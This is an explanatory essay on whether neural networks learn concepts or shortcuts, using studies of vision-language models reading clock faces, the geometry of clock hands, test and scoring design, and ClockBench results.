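# Whether neural networks learn concepts or only patterns: evidence from clocks, dials and visual puzzles

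## What is the difference between having a concept and matching a pattern?

A neural network learns a task from examples rather than from a rule written by a programmer. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. The finished network may have learned the rule behind the answers, or only something that tends to go along with them. In 2025 GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, read ordinary clock faces with an average error of just under four minutes. When Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, gave it clocks with thin, arrow-tipped hands, the average error rose to about an hour.

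People who can tell the time can still do it when the hands get thinner, so the model's failure on thinner hands may mean it never had the concept. That depends on what having a concept means, and researchers disagree about that. Clocks are useful for studying the question because the rule for reading them is short. At hour $h$ and minute $m$, the hour hand stands $30h + m/2$ degrees clockwise from twelve and the minute hand stands at $6m$ degrees. The rest of the picture matters only for finding the dial and telling one hand from the other.

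### Patterns, shortcuts and concepts

A pattern is a regularity that predicts the answer in the training examples, whether or not it is the reason the answer is right. For example, in most pictures of clocks, the thicker hand is the hour hand. Some patterns are shortcuts, which give right answers on the usual test but wrong ones when they no longer agree with the true rule. A concept is a grasp of a rule or relation that holds when appearances change, responds to the changes that matter, and can be used in new combinations and tasks. On these definitions, the true rule is itself a pattern, so a network with a concept has also matched a pattern, and the dispute is over which pattern a network has matched.

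In a toy experiment reported in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons at top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position and ignore shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, and nothing in them favoured sorting by shape over sorting by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller).

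Researchers call test cases in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training cases, and out-of-distribution when they differ in some stated way. An in-distribution test cannot distinguish between the three star-and-moon rules, however many pictures it contains, because all three pass it. Geirhos and colleagues describe larger examples with the same structure, including image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did poorly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

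They also note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, could not have taken the position shortcut, so the shortcuts open to a system depend on its design as well as its data. They concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Convention settles this for clocks, but it may not for abstract puzzles.

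### From picture to answer

The systems in the recent clock experiments are mostly vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Companies seldom publish the full design of their commercial models, but the usual design is well known. Software cuts the picture into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels across. A network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, then revises each list over many layers using information from the others. The numbers for a patch in the middle of the hour hand can therefore include information about where the whole hand points. A smaller network converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes them along with the question and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to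 the text and runs the model again, producing an answer such as "10:10" piece by piece. No part of this system measures the angle of a hand unless training has produced a part that does.

Training works on one penalty. For an answer made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it is

$$-\sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid \text{image, question}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

and after each batch of examples the procedure nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it. Developers usually train the encoder on pictures with captions and the language model on text, then train the joined system on pictures with questions and answers. Many add reinforcement learning, which makes answers more probable when a grader scores them well. The formula contains no term for minutes or degrees. Suppose the right answer is 10:10. A model that spreads its remaining belief over 10:09 and 10:11 pays the same as one that spreads it over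 times six hours away, provided both gave the correct tokens the same probability. Nor does the formula contain a term for the rule. A rule forms only if it lowers the penalty, and a shortcut that lowers it equally will do just as well.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples of one task. Developers either adjust all the weights or freeze them and train a small set of additional ones. Scores on similar examples normally go up, but they don't show whether the model has become better at handling clock hands in general or only the particular hands in the fine-tuning pictures.

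### What a concept might require

In the 1980s, philosophers who defended symbol-based theories of the mind against neural networks based much of their case on systematicity, the idea that the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand closely related ones. Anyone who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". If thoughts have parts that recombine, and each part makes the same contribution wherever it occurs, then someone who can understand one of these sentences can understand the other. A learner who had only memorised a phrase book could know one sentence but not the other. The equivalent in clock reading would be a model that reads 3:40 and 7:15 correctly but cannot read 3:15.

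Language models show gaps of this kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "reversal curse", in which a model that learned the name of a celebrity's parent in training often cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. Models easily reverse the facts when both are in the prompt, so the gap lies in how training stored the fact. The curse therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the relation.

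In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) sets a different requirement, abstraction, which means extending a concept to new situations by mapping the essence of one situation onto another. Her example is *bridge*. A vision system may label a photograph of the Golden Gate correctly, but people also understand the bridge of a nose, a bridge loan and bridging a gender gap, and they can use a leg to make a bridge from a couch to a coffee table. She quotes Douglas Hofstadter's definition of a concept as "a package of analogies". By that standard, reading every clock correctly would be only a small part of having the concept, which also lets someone understand a pilot who reports an aircraft at six o'clock.

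In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. With unlimited training data, a developer can get a system to any level of skill at a task, so in his view the skill by itself shows little about how well the system can generalise. His definition is of intelligence rather than concepts, but it could be applied to clocks by counting how many examples of a new kind of dial a model needs before it reads that dial well. Chollet built a set of visual puzzles, ARC, to measure this efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition so closely tied to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at those puzzles, though this objection applies more to ARC than to the idea of measuring efficiency.

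The remaining account, Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), looks inside the model. It starts from features, which are directions in a model's internal space of numbers that correspond to some entity or property. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for photographs of the bridge and descriptions of it in many languages, and reached its strongest values only when the input concerned the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz require more than this correlation, because any system that compresses its input well will contain numbers that correlate with things in the world. The feature must also help cause the behaviour, and the system must use it in a way that explains its success. The researchers who found the feature tested its causal role by forcing it to ten times its normal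 maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then responded that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

A cleaner case is Othello-GPT, a small language model whose developers trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could still read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers so that they represented a disc as the other colour, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the board to choose its moves, at least in a closed world of 64 squares.

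A system can meet one account's standard for having a concept without meeting another's. A bridge feature might pass every causal test but not help a model interpret the phrase "bridge loan", and a system could become fully systematic only after training on so much data that Chollet would not credit it with the concept.

### Three positions on neural networks

One position is that networks only interpolate. They handle a new case by blending what they learned from similar old ones, without understanding why those answers were right. Researchers sympathetic to this view include Fu and colleagues, who conclude from the clock errors that GPT-4.1 "has not learned to tell the time but rather memorized patterns", and Mitchell, who wrote in 2021 that AI systems of the time "almost entirely lack the ability to form humanlike concepts and abstractions". Beckmann and Queloz, who reject the position,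 trace its more recent forms to Mitchell ("heuristics"), Chollet ("program templates") and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati ("procedural knowledge"). Chollet, at least, does not fully fit this position, since the post they cite describes "a continuous spectrum between reusing program templates you've learned, and actual reasoning".

Others hold that concepts form once the data are varied enough. Beckmann and Queloz explain how this could happen. A model's training data describe the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways, in hundreds of languages and from every angle, and this variety "incentivizes the model to unify these inputs by forming an internal representation", because storing each description separately would be a poor way to predict the next word. Fu and colleagues similarly blame clock failures on too little variety in the training pictures, though they doubt that adding examples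 for each new failure can scale. Geirhos and colleagues were more sceptical in 2020. They pointed out that shortcuts survive in very large datasets, since cows stand on grass most of the time and a larger collection of photographs will show the same pattern.

An experiment that Beckmann and Queloz recount suggests that variety is only part of the story. Researchers trained a one-layer network on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock face with 113 hours, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorised its training sums and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the same sums, accuracy on unseen ones shot up to nearly 100%. Inside, the researchers found that the network had turned each number $a$ into an angle $2\pi k a/113$ and was combining angles by the school formulas, such as

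$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y.$$

It did so at five values of $k$ at once, because one circle alone gives neighbouring answers nearly equal scores, while the five together single out the right one. The data stayed the same as the network moved from memorising to using the rule. The switch was caused by weight decay, an extra penalty on large weights that favours compact solutions, and the researchers did not see it happen without that penalty. This is a toy network on a toy task, but it shows that a network can replace stored answers with a rule.

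Beckmann and Queloz take a third position: the question has a separate answer for each concept, and the answers come in degrees. They write that what matters is "which kinds of mechanisms are discharging a given task within a single model". They describe language models as a "motley mix" of memorised fragments, shallow heuristics and real rules, all running in parallel. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to rely less on its board representation and more on simpler shortcuts near the end of a game, when few squares are left. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026), a work in formal logic, notes that philosophers widely allow understanding to come in degrees while treating knowledge as all or nothing. Beckmann and Queloz's position fits the evidence best, but it is also the hardest to refute, since almost any mixture of successes and failures is compatible with it. It is useful only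 when someone says in advance which concept a model has, to what degree, and what result would count against that claim.

### Four working marks

Experiments can test whether a model has a concept by looking for four signs. The first is stability under irrelevant change, so a new typeface, a tinted dial or a different style of hand should not change the reading. The second is sensitivity to relevant change, so when the minute hand moves six degrees, the answer should change by one minute. Stability alone is not enough, because a model that answers 10:10 to every picture is perfectly stable. The third is use in new combinations. A model that has seen a certain hour, a certain minute and a certain style of dial separately should be able to read them together. The fourth is use across tasks. The same understanding should let the model read a time, draw the hands for a given time, say which of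 two clocks is ahead, and notice that no working clock has its hour hand exactly on three when its minute hand is on six.

A failure on any of these doesn't show which part of the task went wrong, because reading a clock depends on simpler concepts such as length, direction and relative position. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) first tests a model on recognising objects, then on their absolute positions, then on their relative positions, before attributing more complex abilities to it.

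People who can state a rule correctly usually understand it, but a model may not, so a test for concepts should also check use across tasks. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People misunderstand things in a few orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that marks each example as valid or not, and $f^*$ is the correct one. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any *human* interpretation agreeing with $f^*$ on the set agrees with it everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages of legend, when it answers the whole keystone correctly and still has $f \neq f^*$, so it can pass an exam built for people without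 understanding the subject.

In the researchers' main example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, fills in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that it doesn't rhyme. To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time both at producing an example and at editing one. Their reported failure rate on yes-or-no classification is 0.55, but 1 on that scale means chance, so they got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong. The researchers also asked the models to judge examples they had just produced. On a similar scale, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means chance, disagreement ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

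These are text tasks, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can infer little about current systems from the rates. The comparison with people is also limited, because Mancoridis and colleagues address the worry that humans might fail the same tasks by giving examples of errors no competent person would make, rather than human scores. Even so, stating a rule and applying it are separate abilities in these models, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

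Some would reject the four marks. An interpolationist would call them insufficient, since a large enough table of stored answers, like the "Blockhead" that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, could pass any finite set of tests. Defenders of systematicity would want the new combinations to follow from the structure of the representations, which a run of successes doesn't establish. Chollet would object that the marks ignore how much training the performance required, and Mitchell would object that they don't extend beyond dials. Beckmann and Queloz agree that behaviour cannot settle the matter, because broad success may come from one compact rule or from many heuristics that happen to give the same answers, and only examining the network's internals can show which.

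The four marks of having a concept are also too strict for neural networks. The addition network only adds modulo 113, so it fails on use across tasks, yet Beckmann and Queloz place what it does at the top of their hierarchy of understanding. If that ranking is reasonable, the marks are better read as four separate measurements, each with its own score, than as requirements that must all be met.

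## How can a test tell a concept from a pattern?

A test can separate a concept from a pattern only if it includes pictures for which the rule and the shortcut give different answers. Such pictures are easy to make with clocks, because a short program can draw any time on any dial and the positions of the hands determine the right answer. A reader can also use those positions to tell the hour hand from the minute hand, even when the two look identical.

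### The geometry of the hands

With $\theta_h$ for the hour hand's angle and $\theta_m$ for the minute hand's, the rule for reading a clock is

$$\theta_h = 30\left(h + \frac{m}{60}\right), \qquad \theta_m = 6m.$$

Multiplying the hour hand's angle by 12 gives $360h + 6m$. Whole turns make no difference to where a hand points, so the $360h$ drops out, and what remains is the angle of the minute hand:

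$$\theta_m \equiv 12\,\theta_h \pmod{360}.$$

The hour hand alone fixes the time. If it stands at 77.5°, the minute hand has turned 12 × 77.5° = 930° since 12:00, which is two full turns plus 210°, so the time must be 2:35. The minute hand repeats this information but is easier to read, because it moves 6° a minute while the hour hand moves half a degree. In *It's About Time*, Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2021) call the hour hand's position a "redundancy cue" for reading clocks in photographs.

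This redundancy can reveal when a reader has swapped the hands. Suppose a clock has two identical hands, one on the three and one on the twelve. If the hand on the three were the minute hand, the time would be 12:15 and the hour hand would be 7.5° past the twelve. The other hand is exactly on the twelve, so the time is 3:00. At 2:35, the hour hand is at 77.5° and the minute hand is at 210°. Swapping them gives about 7:13, but the hour hand would then be at about 216.5°, not 210°. In each case the reader can try both assignments and keep the one in which the hour hand's position matches the minutes, without using thickness or length.

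The network that Yang and colleagues built did not do this. It read 10:31 as 6:51 on a clock whose hands looked about equally long, although at 6:51 the hour hand would be almost at the seven, some 20° past the hand that the network took for the hour hand. In *It's Time to Get It Right*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) use swapped times as wrong answers when training vision-language models, and call them "geometrically consistent". That is only loosely true, because their formula turns 3:30 into 6:18, when the hour hand should be 9° past the six, but in a picture of 3:30 the hand that would have to be the hour hand is exactly on the six.

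At some moments the swapped reading is valid too, and the check fails. The constraint then has to hold both ways round, so that $\theta_m \equiv 12\theta_h$ and $\theta_h \equiv 12\theta_m$. Substituting one into the other gives

$$\theta_h \equiv 144\,\theta_h, \quad\text{so}\quad 143\,\theta_h \equiv 0 \pmod{360},$$

which has 143 solutions, $\theta_h = 360k/143$ for $k = 0, 1, \dots, 142$. In 11 of them the hands lie on top of each other and swapping them changes nothing. That leaves 132 ambiguous instants in twelve hours. The mathematics magazine Plus reaches the same number by imagining a third hand that turns twelve times as fast as the minute hand, so that it always points where the minute hand would be if the real minute hand were the hour hand. It goes round 144 times while the hour hand goes round once, so the two meet 143 times.

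The 143 solutions come about five minutes and two seconds apart. The puzzle-maker Henry Dudeney asked for the first ambiguous time after noon, which ProofWiki gives as 5/143 of a minute past 12:05. Apart from twelve o'clock, none of the solutions falls exactly on a whole minute, but some come very close. At 4:47 the hands stand at 143.5° and 282°, and at 9:24 at 144° and 282°. If the hands look alike, nobody could tell these two times apart by eye.

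Between these instants the mismatch rises to 15° and falls back, so over twelve hours every size from 0° to 15° occurs equally often. A test of whether a model uses the constraint should include times such as 6:00, when the mismatch is the full 15°, and leave out 4:47.

### Designing the pictures

The simplest test is to leave some times out of training and see whether the model can read them. A model that passes cannot have stored a separate answer for each of the 720 minutes on the dial. It may still have interpolated, since 3:15 looks almost the same as 3:14 and 3:16. Leaving out a whole block, such as 20 to 25 minutes past every hour, makes the test harder, because the minute hand then points to positions that were not in training. Another test leaves out certain pairings of hour and minute but keeps each hour and each minute in other pairings, to see whether the model can combine them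 in new ways.

These designs work only when the experimenter controls the training data, and even then the experimenter has to check that the test items are new to the model. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, trained an image generator to draw clocks at a requested time. They tested it mainly on quarter-hours, then added 48 less regular times. As they point out, their training pictures covered 712 of the 720 possible times, so the model had already seen most of the added ones.

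Testing a network on dial styles left out of its training can change the result a lot. When Yang and colleagues trained their network on plain computer-drawn clocks, it got the hour right on 98.1% of them and the minute on 99.7%. On photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, it read 12.2% of clocks correctly. They then added blur, shadows, stray lines and tilted views to the training clocks, and added a component that straightens the dial. Accuracy fell to about 95% on the drawn clocks but rose to 59.6% on the photographs, so the score on familiar clocks was a misleading guide to how well the network read unfamiliar ones.

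But photographs differ from drawings in many ways at once, so a failure on photographs doesn't show which difference caused it. Changing the source of the images also doesn't guarantee a change of style. Choi and colleagues sensibly trained on clocks from four image collections and tested on clocks from three others, but ordinary wall clocks appear in all seven.

Matched pairs give more control. *State Beyond Appearance* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests stability with rendered pairs that show the same time under different lighting or from a different angle, and sensitivity with pairs that show neighbouring times under similar conditions. A model that answered 10:10 to everything would look stable, and *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, gave that answer to 72.88% of real clock pictures. A test is safer if it awards a point only when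 the model gets both pictures in a pair right, and requires this on both types of pair.

The picture's resolution also limits how well neighbouring times can be told apart. On a dial with a 100-pixel minute hand, one minute moves the tip about 10 pixels, which is less than the width of a typical patch in a vision encoder. The tip of a 60-pixel hour hand moves only half a pixel. If a model fails on such a pair, the experimenter should first check that the difference is still present after the software resizes the picture.

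Altering one part of a clock can reveal which cue a model relies on, provided that nothing else changes. Fu and colleagues thinned the hands and added arrowheads at the same time. They attribute the resulting swaps of the hour and minute hands mainly to reliance on thickness, which is plausible, but the arrowheads could also have contributed. Separate tests could thin the hands without adding arrowheads and add arrowheads without thinning the hands. An even better test would use a thick minute hand and a thin hour hand, so that reading by thickness and reading by geometry give different times and the answer shows which the model used.

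Fu and colleagues also ran a single-hand control. They drew 60 dials with only a normal hour hand, one for each minute mark, and 60 with only the altered hand, and asked GPT-4.1 which mark the hand pointed to. The average errors were 6.5° and 8.1°. Because the gap is small, they conclude that difficulty seeing the altered hand's direction cannot fully explain the model's poor readings of complete clocks. The comparison is fair, but the model read even the normal hour hand less accurately alone than on complete normal clocks, where its average error was 2.4°. A one-handed dial is an unusual picture, and naming a tick mark is an unusual question. A single-hand test can therefore show that a model is able to see a hand's direction, but a poor score doesn't prove that it can't do so on a real clock.

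Follow-up questions about the same picture can help locate an error. Suppose a model reads 3:00 as 12:15 and, when asked for the time 40 minutes later, answers 12:55. It misread the clock but added correctly. However, the model can answer the second question from its first answer, without using the picture again. To test whether it can use a concept across tasks, the experimenter needs to ask the follow-up in a fresh conversation or ask about something the first reading leaves out, such as which hand is longer.

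ClockBench, a benchmark published by Alek Safar in 2025, includes follow-up questions and clocks that show impossible times. An impossible clock directly tests whether a model recognizes that the positions of the two hands must agree. If the minute hand is exactly on the six and the hour hand is exactly on the three, the hour hand is 15° from the nearest position it could have on a working clock. A model that answers "3:30" has probably read each hand separately without comparing them. But many people would also answer 3:30, assuming the clock was badly made, unless someone had told them to expect impossible times. The test also needs plenty of valid clocks, since a model could otherwise score well by calling every clock impossible.

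### Scoring the answers

Under exact match, an answer counts only if the hour and minute are both right, so a random guess succeeds once in 720 tries. Even people often can't tell 3:14 from 3:15 on a clock without a second hand. Yang and colleagues therefore allow an error of one minute in either direction, which they consider close to the limit of human readability, and Choi and colleagues allow two minutes.

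A tolerance changes some scores far more than others. The table shows what four imaginary readers would score on a test that uses every minute of the dial equally often.

| Reader | Exact | Within 1 minute | Within 2 minutes | Within 5 minutes | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 180 min |
| Rounds to the nearest quarter-hour | 7% | 20% | 33% | 73% | 3.7 min |
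| Rounds to the nearest five minutes | 20% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 1.2 min |
| Reads perfectly but swaps the hands on one clock in five | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | about 36 min |

If a test accepts answers within two minutes of the correct time, someone who knows only where the twelve numerals are gets full marks. If it accepts answers within five minutes, someone who can recognise only quarter-hours gets nearly three-quarters of the marks. Both tolerances still reveal when a reader swaps the hands. A loose tolerance can therefore test whether a model tells the hands apart, but not whether it can read the minute hand between numerals.

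Average error has to go round the dial. Counted in minutes after twelve, 11:59 is 719 and 12:01 is 1, and plain subtraction puts them 718 minutes apart. For two times $a$ and $b$, the right distance is

$$d(a,b) = \min\bigl(|a-b|,\; 720-|a-b|\bigr).$$

If the error in reading a clock is measured the shorter way around the dial, it can never exceed six hours, and random guesses are off by three hours on average. With plain subtraction the average would be four hours, so the same score can look better or worse depending on the formula. Choi and colleagues report an average error of 157 minutes for Llama-3.2-11B before they trained it on clocks, close to the 180 minutes expected from guessing. For a single hand, guessing gives an average error of 90°. Güzelant and colleagues tested four image generators without special training and found average errors between 88° and 92°, as measured by their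 automatic readers.

An average error also combines different kinds of mistake. A reader who swaps the hands on one clock in five but reads the rest exactly has an average error almost ten times that of a reader who always rounds to the nearest quarter-hour. Reporting each hand's error and the number of swaps separately avoids much of this confusion. Choi and colleagues score each model twice, once normally and once accepting swapped readings as correct, and use the difference to estimate how many errors are swaps.

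Chance levels are calculated as if every time were equally common in the test, but some times are more common than others in photographs. Choi and colleagues removed many pictures of 10:10 from their collection, yet 1,759 of the remaining 12,483 clocks have ten as the hour. If the test portion had the same mix, a model that always answered "ten" would get the hour right 14% of the time. Four of the vision-language models that Choi and colleagues tested without extra training got the hour right 11% to 14% of the time. Those models should be compared with the best constant answer, which they may not have beaten.

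Comparing scores across papers is risky, even when the pictures are similar. Yang and colleagues report accuracies between 77% and 80% for their system on three sets of images. Choi and colleagues tested the same system on a larger set from the same three sources, with a looser tolerance, and report 18.5%. A looser tolerance cannot lower a score, so the drop must have another cause, perhaps a difference in how each group cropped the clocks or ran the network.

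When the task is to draw a clock, a person or a program must read the drawing, which adds another source of error. Güzelant and colleagues had three automatic systems read the same 960 drawings of times other than quarter-hours. The share read as correct was 50.7% with GPT-5.6, 46.7% with Claude Opus 5 and 77.6% with Yang and colleagues' network. The three results were much closer for quarter-hours. Because the systems read identical drawings, at least some of the disagreement must come from the systems themselves. The human annotators read only quarter-hour drawings, so their readings can't show which system was right about the other times.

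### From a score to a conclusion

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the test. Companies rarely publish their training data, so Fu and colleagues could only guess that GPT-4.1 read their standard clocks well because its developers had added more clocks to its training data. The problem can remain even if the training data contains no exact copies of the test. Güzelant and colleagues drew on a public set of a million synthetic clocks, which is about 1,400 for each of the 720 times a dial can show to the minute. Training on that set would cover almost every time but leave out many dial styles.

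Duplicates can also enter through overlapping collections. Choi and colleagues removed pictures that appeared both in COCO, which they used for testing, and in Visual Genome, which they used for training. This prevents overlap in their own training stage, but the models they started from may already have been trained on COCO. Publishing a test creates the same risk for future models. Fu and colleagues put their clocks online, so a later model might score better because it reads clocks better or because it was trained on those pictures. Drawing new clocks in unpublished styles is an easy remedy, but most other visual tests lack one like it.

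Some pictures have no single right answer. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had models process clocks that patients had drawn by hand for the Mini-Cog, a short screening test for dementia. Ambiguous drawings accounted for 62.3% of the errors, and in those cases the researchers judged the model's reading reasonable. Computer-drawn clocks have an exact answer, but they can still be ambiguous. For example, a clock showing 4:47 with hands of equal length would be a bad test item because it could also be read as 9:24.

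Claims about what people can do often rest on little evidence. Fu and colleagues write that a person could read their altered clocks "with no difficulty" but report no human test. Their claim is probably right for the clocks with thin hands but less certain for those with distorted dials. Güzelant and colleagues had three people each read 140 drawings. Three readers are enough to check the drawings but too few to estimate how well people in general read them. If three people all succeed at a task, up to 63% of the population could still fail it, by the usual 95% confidence limit. Showing the same three people more drawings doesn't lower that limit.

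Small test sets cause a similar problem. Choi and colleagues report that their trained model scored 23.1% on 12 flipped clocks, against 46.9% on normal ones, and call this severe degradation. The 23.1% can't be quite right, because the nearest possible score is three out of 12, or 25%. More importantly, three correct answers out of 12 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 5% to 57%, which includes the score on normal clocks. The model may well be bad at flipped clocks, but 12 pictures are too few to establish that.

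Even with clean data and enough pictures, we still have to infer what a model can do from what it did. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applies an old distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who knows the grammar of a language still makes mistakes when tired. Firestone argues that fair comparisons may require giving machines some human limitations, giving people some of the machine's limitations, or fitting the task to each. For clocks, an experimenter could show people the picture at the resolution the encoder receives, or tell both people and models that some clocks will be impossible.

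A model may misread a clock because of a slip in visuospatial skill, planning, working memory or sustained attention, all of which *Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) lists as parts of the task. It may also read the clock correctly and then slip when putting the answer into the requested format. But if every failure counts as a slip in performance, no result could ever show that a model lacks the concept, so the explanation should be testable. If low resolution is to blame, larger pictures should fix the problem, and if the model misunderstood the question, clearer instructions should.

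A correct answer can also mislead, because it may be a guess. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* describes an ammeter, a dial that measures electric current, with its pointer at 20 amps. GPT-5 read it as 26. GPT-5-Mini, a smaller version, was clearly unsure and more or less guessed 20. On that picture alone, the guess scores higher than the attempted reading. Moving the pointer a little at a time and asking again would help distinguish reading from guessing, because a model that is reading the dial, even badly, should change its answer as the pointer moves.

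## How well do models read clocks and dials?

In early 2025, none of seven well-known vision-language models could read a clock showing exactly two o'clock. *Lost in Time* tested them on 62 clocks of six kinds: ordinary dials, black dials, dials with Roman numerals, dials without a second hand, clocks with arrows for hands, and an "easy" group set on the hour. Each prompt contained one picture and the question of what time the clock showed, with no worked examples.

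Google's Gemini 2.0 read 14 of the 62 clocks exactly right, or 22.6%. GPT-4o got five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet four and OpenAI's o1 three, while three smaller open models got four between them. The open models' average errors ran from 180 to 186 minutes, no better than the 180 expected from guessing. Scores were low mainly because the errors were large, although exact match is also a harsh standard, especially on a clock with a second hand. Gemini's average error was 108 minutes, mostly from getting the hour wrong, since its minutes were off by only 6.4 on average.

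An appendix lists which models failed at each whole hour. Assuming the set had one easy clock for each whole hour, Gemini read nine of those 12 clocks and only five of the other 50. Across all seven models, at least 23 of the 30 correct readings came from the easy group. Six models got 12:00 right, where the hands overlap and don't need to be told apart. All seven failed at 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00. GPT-4o and Claude could read 3:00 but not 4:00, a gap in systematicity that would be very strange in a person.

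The researchers also showed the models yearly calendars and asked questions such as which weekday the 153rd day falls on. The model o1 answered 80% of these questions correctly, but read only three of the 62 clocks correctly. It could clearly do arithmetic with dates, but its calendar score doesn't show that it could read the picture, because a model can work out many weekdays from the year alone.

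### What ClockBench asks

ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025, is larger and deliberately harder. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes the launch version. Safar drew 36 clock faces from scratch and made five clocks with each, for 180 in all. The faces vary in numerals, orientation, hour markers and background, and some are mirrored. Thirty-seven of the clocks show impossible times.

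Each clock comes with four questions, for 720 in total. The first asks whether the clock shows a valid time and, if so, what time it is, including the seconds and the date if the dial has them. The other three ask the model to add or subtract time, turn one hand through a given angle, and convert the time from New York to other cities. Safar set a different margin of error for each kind of clock, with the widest for clocks with only an hour hand.

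One test compared five people with 11 models from six companies. The people scored 89.1% at reading the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%. GPT-5 came third with 8.4%. On 61.7% of the clocks, no model's reading was correct. The people's median error was three minutes, while the models' medians ranged from one hour to about three. The people's average error was much higher than their median, at 47 minutes, so a few of their readings must have been hours out.

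xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.7%. It called 63.3% of the clocks invalid, when only 20.6% were, and according to The Decoder this gave it more correct answers overall than any other model. That is possible only if the published score left the impossible clocks out. The percentages fit this explanation. GPT-5's 8.4% is 12 out of the 143 valid clocks, and no whole number out of 180 rounds to it.

### A year of scores

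The best score rose quickly after the launch. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* gave it as 39.4% in January 2026. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, put GPT-5.4 High at 50.6% and people at about 90%. Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) reported that the best model had reached 66.7% by mid-September.

These numbers probably don't all measure the same thing. A copy of the benchmark's website, ClockBench's *Clock Bench*, has a later leaderboard on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 18.9% instead of 13.3%, and GPT-5 High scores 11.1% instead of 8.4%. Every score on that leaderboard corresponds to a whole number of clocks out of 180, as do 50.6% and 66.7%. None of the three record scores since the launch corresponds to a whole number out of the 143 valid clocks. The benchmark seems to have switched from counting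 only valid clocks to counting all 180, with credit for rejecting an impossible one. If so, a model that answered "invalid" to every picture would score 20.6%, which is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18.9%.

The table allows for this with the worst-case assumption that the best model rejected all 37 impossible clocks and got the rest of its score from valid ones.

| Date | Best score | Correct answers | Share of valid clocks read, at least |
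|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 19 of 143 | 13% |
| January 2026 | 39.4% | 71 of 180 | 24% |
| AI Index 2026 | 50.6% | 91 of 180 | 38% |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | 120 of 180 | 58% |

The improvement is real, even if the first gain was smaller than it looks. The best model of September 2026 read at least 58% of the valid clocks, compared with 13% a year earlier and 89% for people. But the scores don't show why models improved. Developers may have trained them on many more clocks, as Fu and colleagues suspected of GPT-4.1, or the models may have become better at seeing fine detail in general.

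### Arithmetic and long reasoning

When a model tested at the launch read a clock correctly, it almost always got the other three questions right too. This indicates that the difficulty was in reading the dial rather than working with times. It is weaker evidence that the models could use a concept of clock time across tasks, because all three follow-up questions, even the one about turning a hand through 90 degrees, can be answered by arithmetic on the first answer. The evidence also comes from few cases, since the best model read only 19 valid clocks correctly, and those were probably the easier ones.

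On the later leaderboard, two models surprisingly scored much lower in the versions that reason at length before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% in its plain "Instruct" version and 14.4% in its "Thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, the reasoning version, scored 11.1%.

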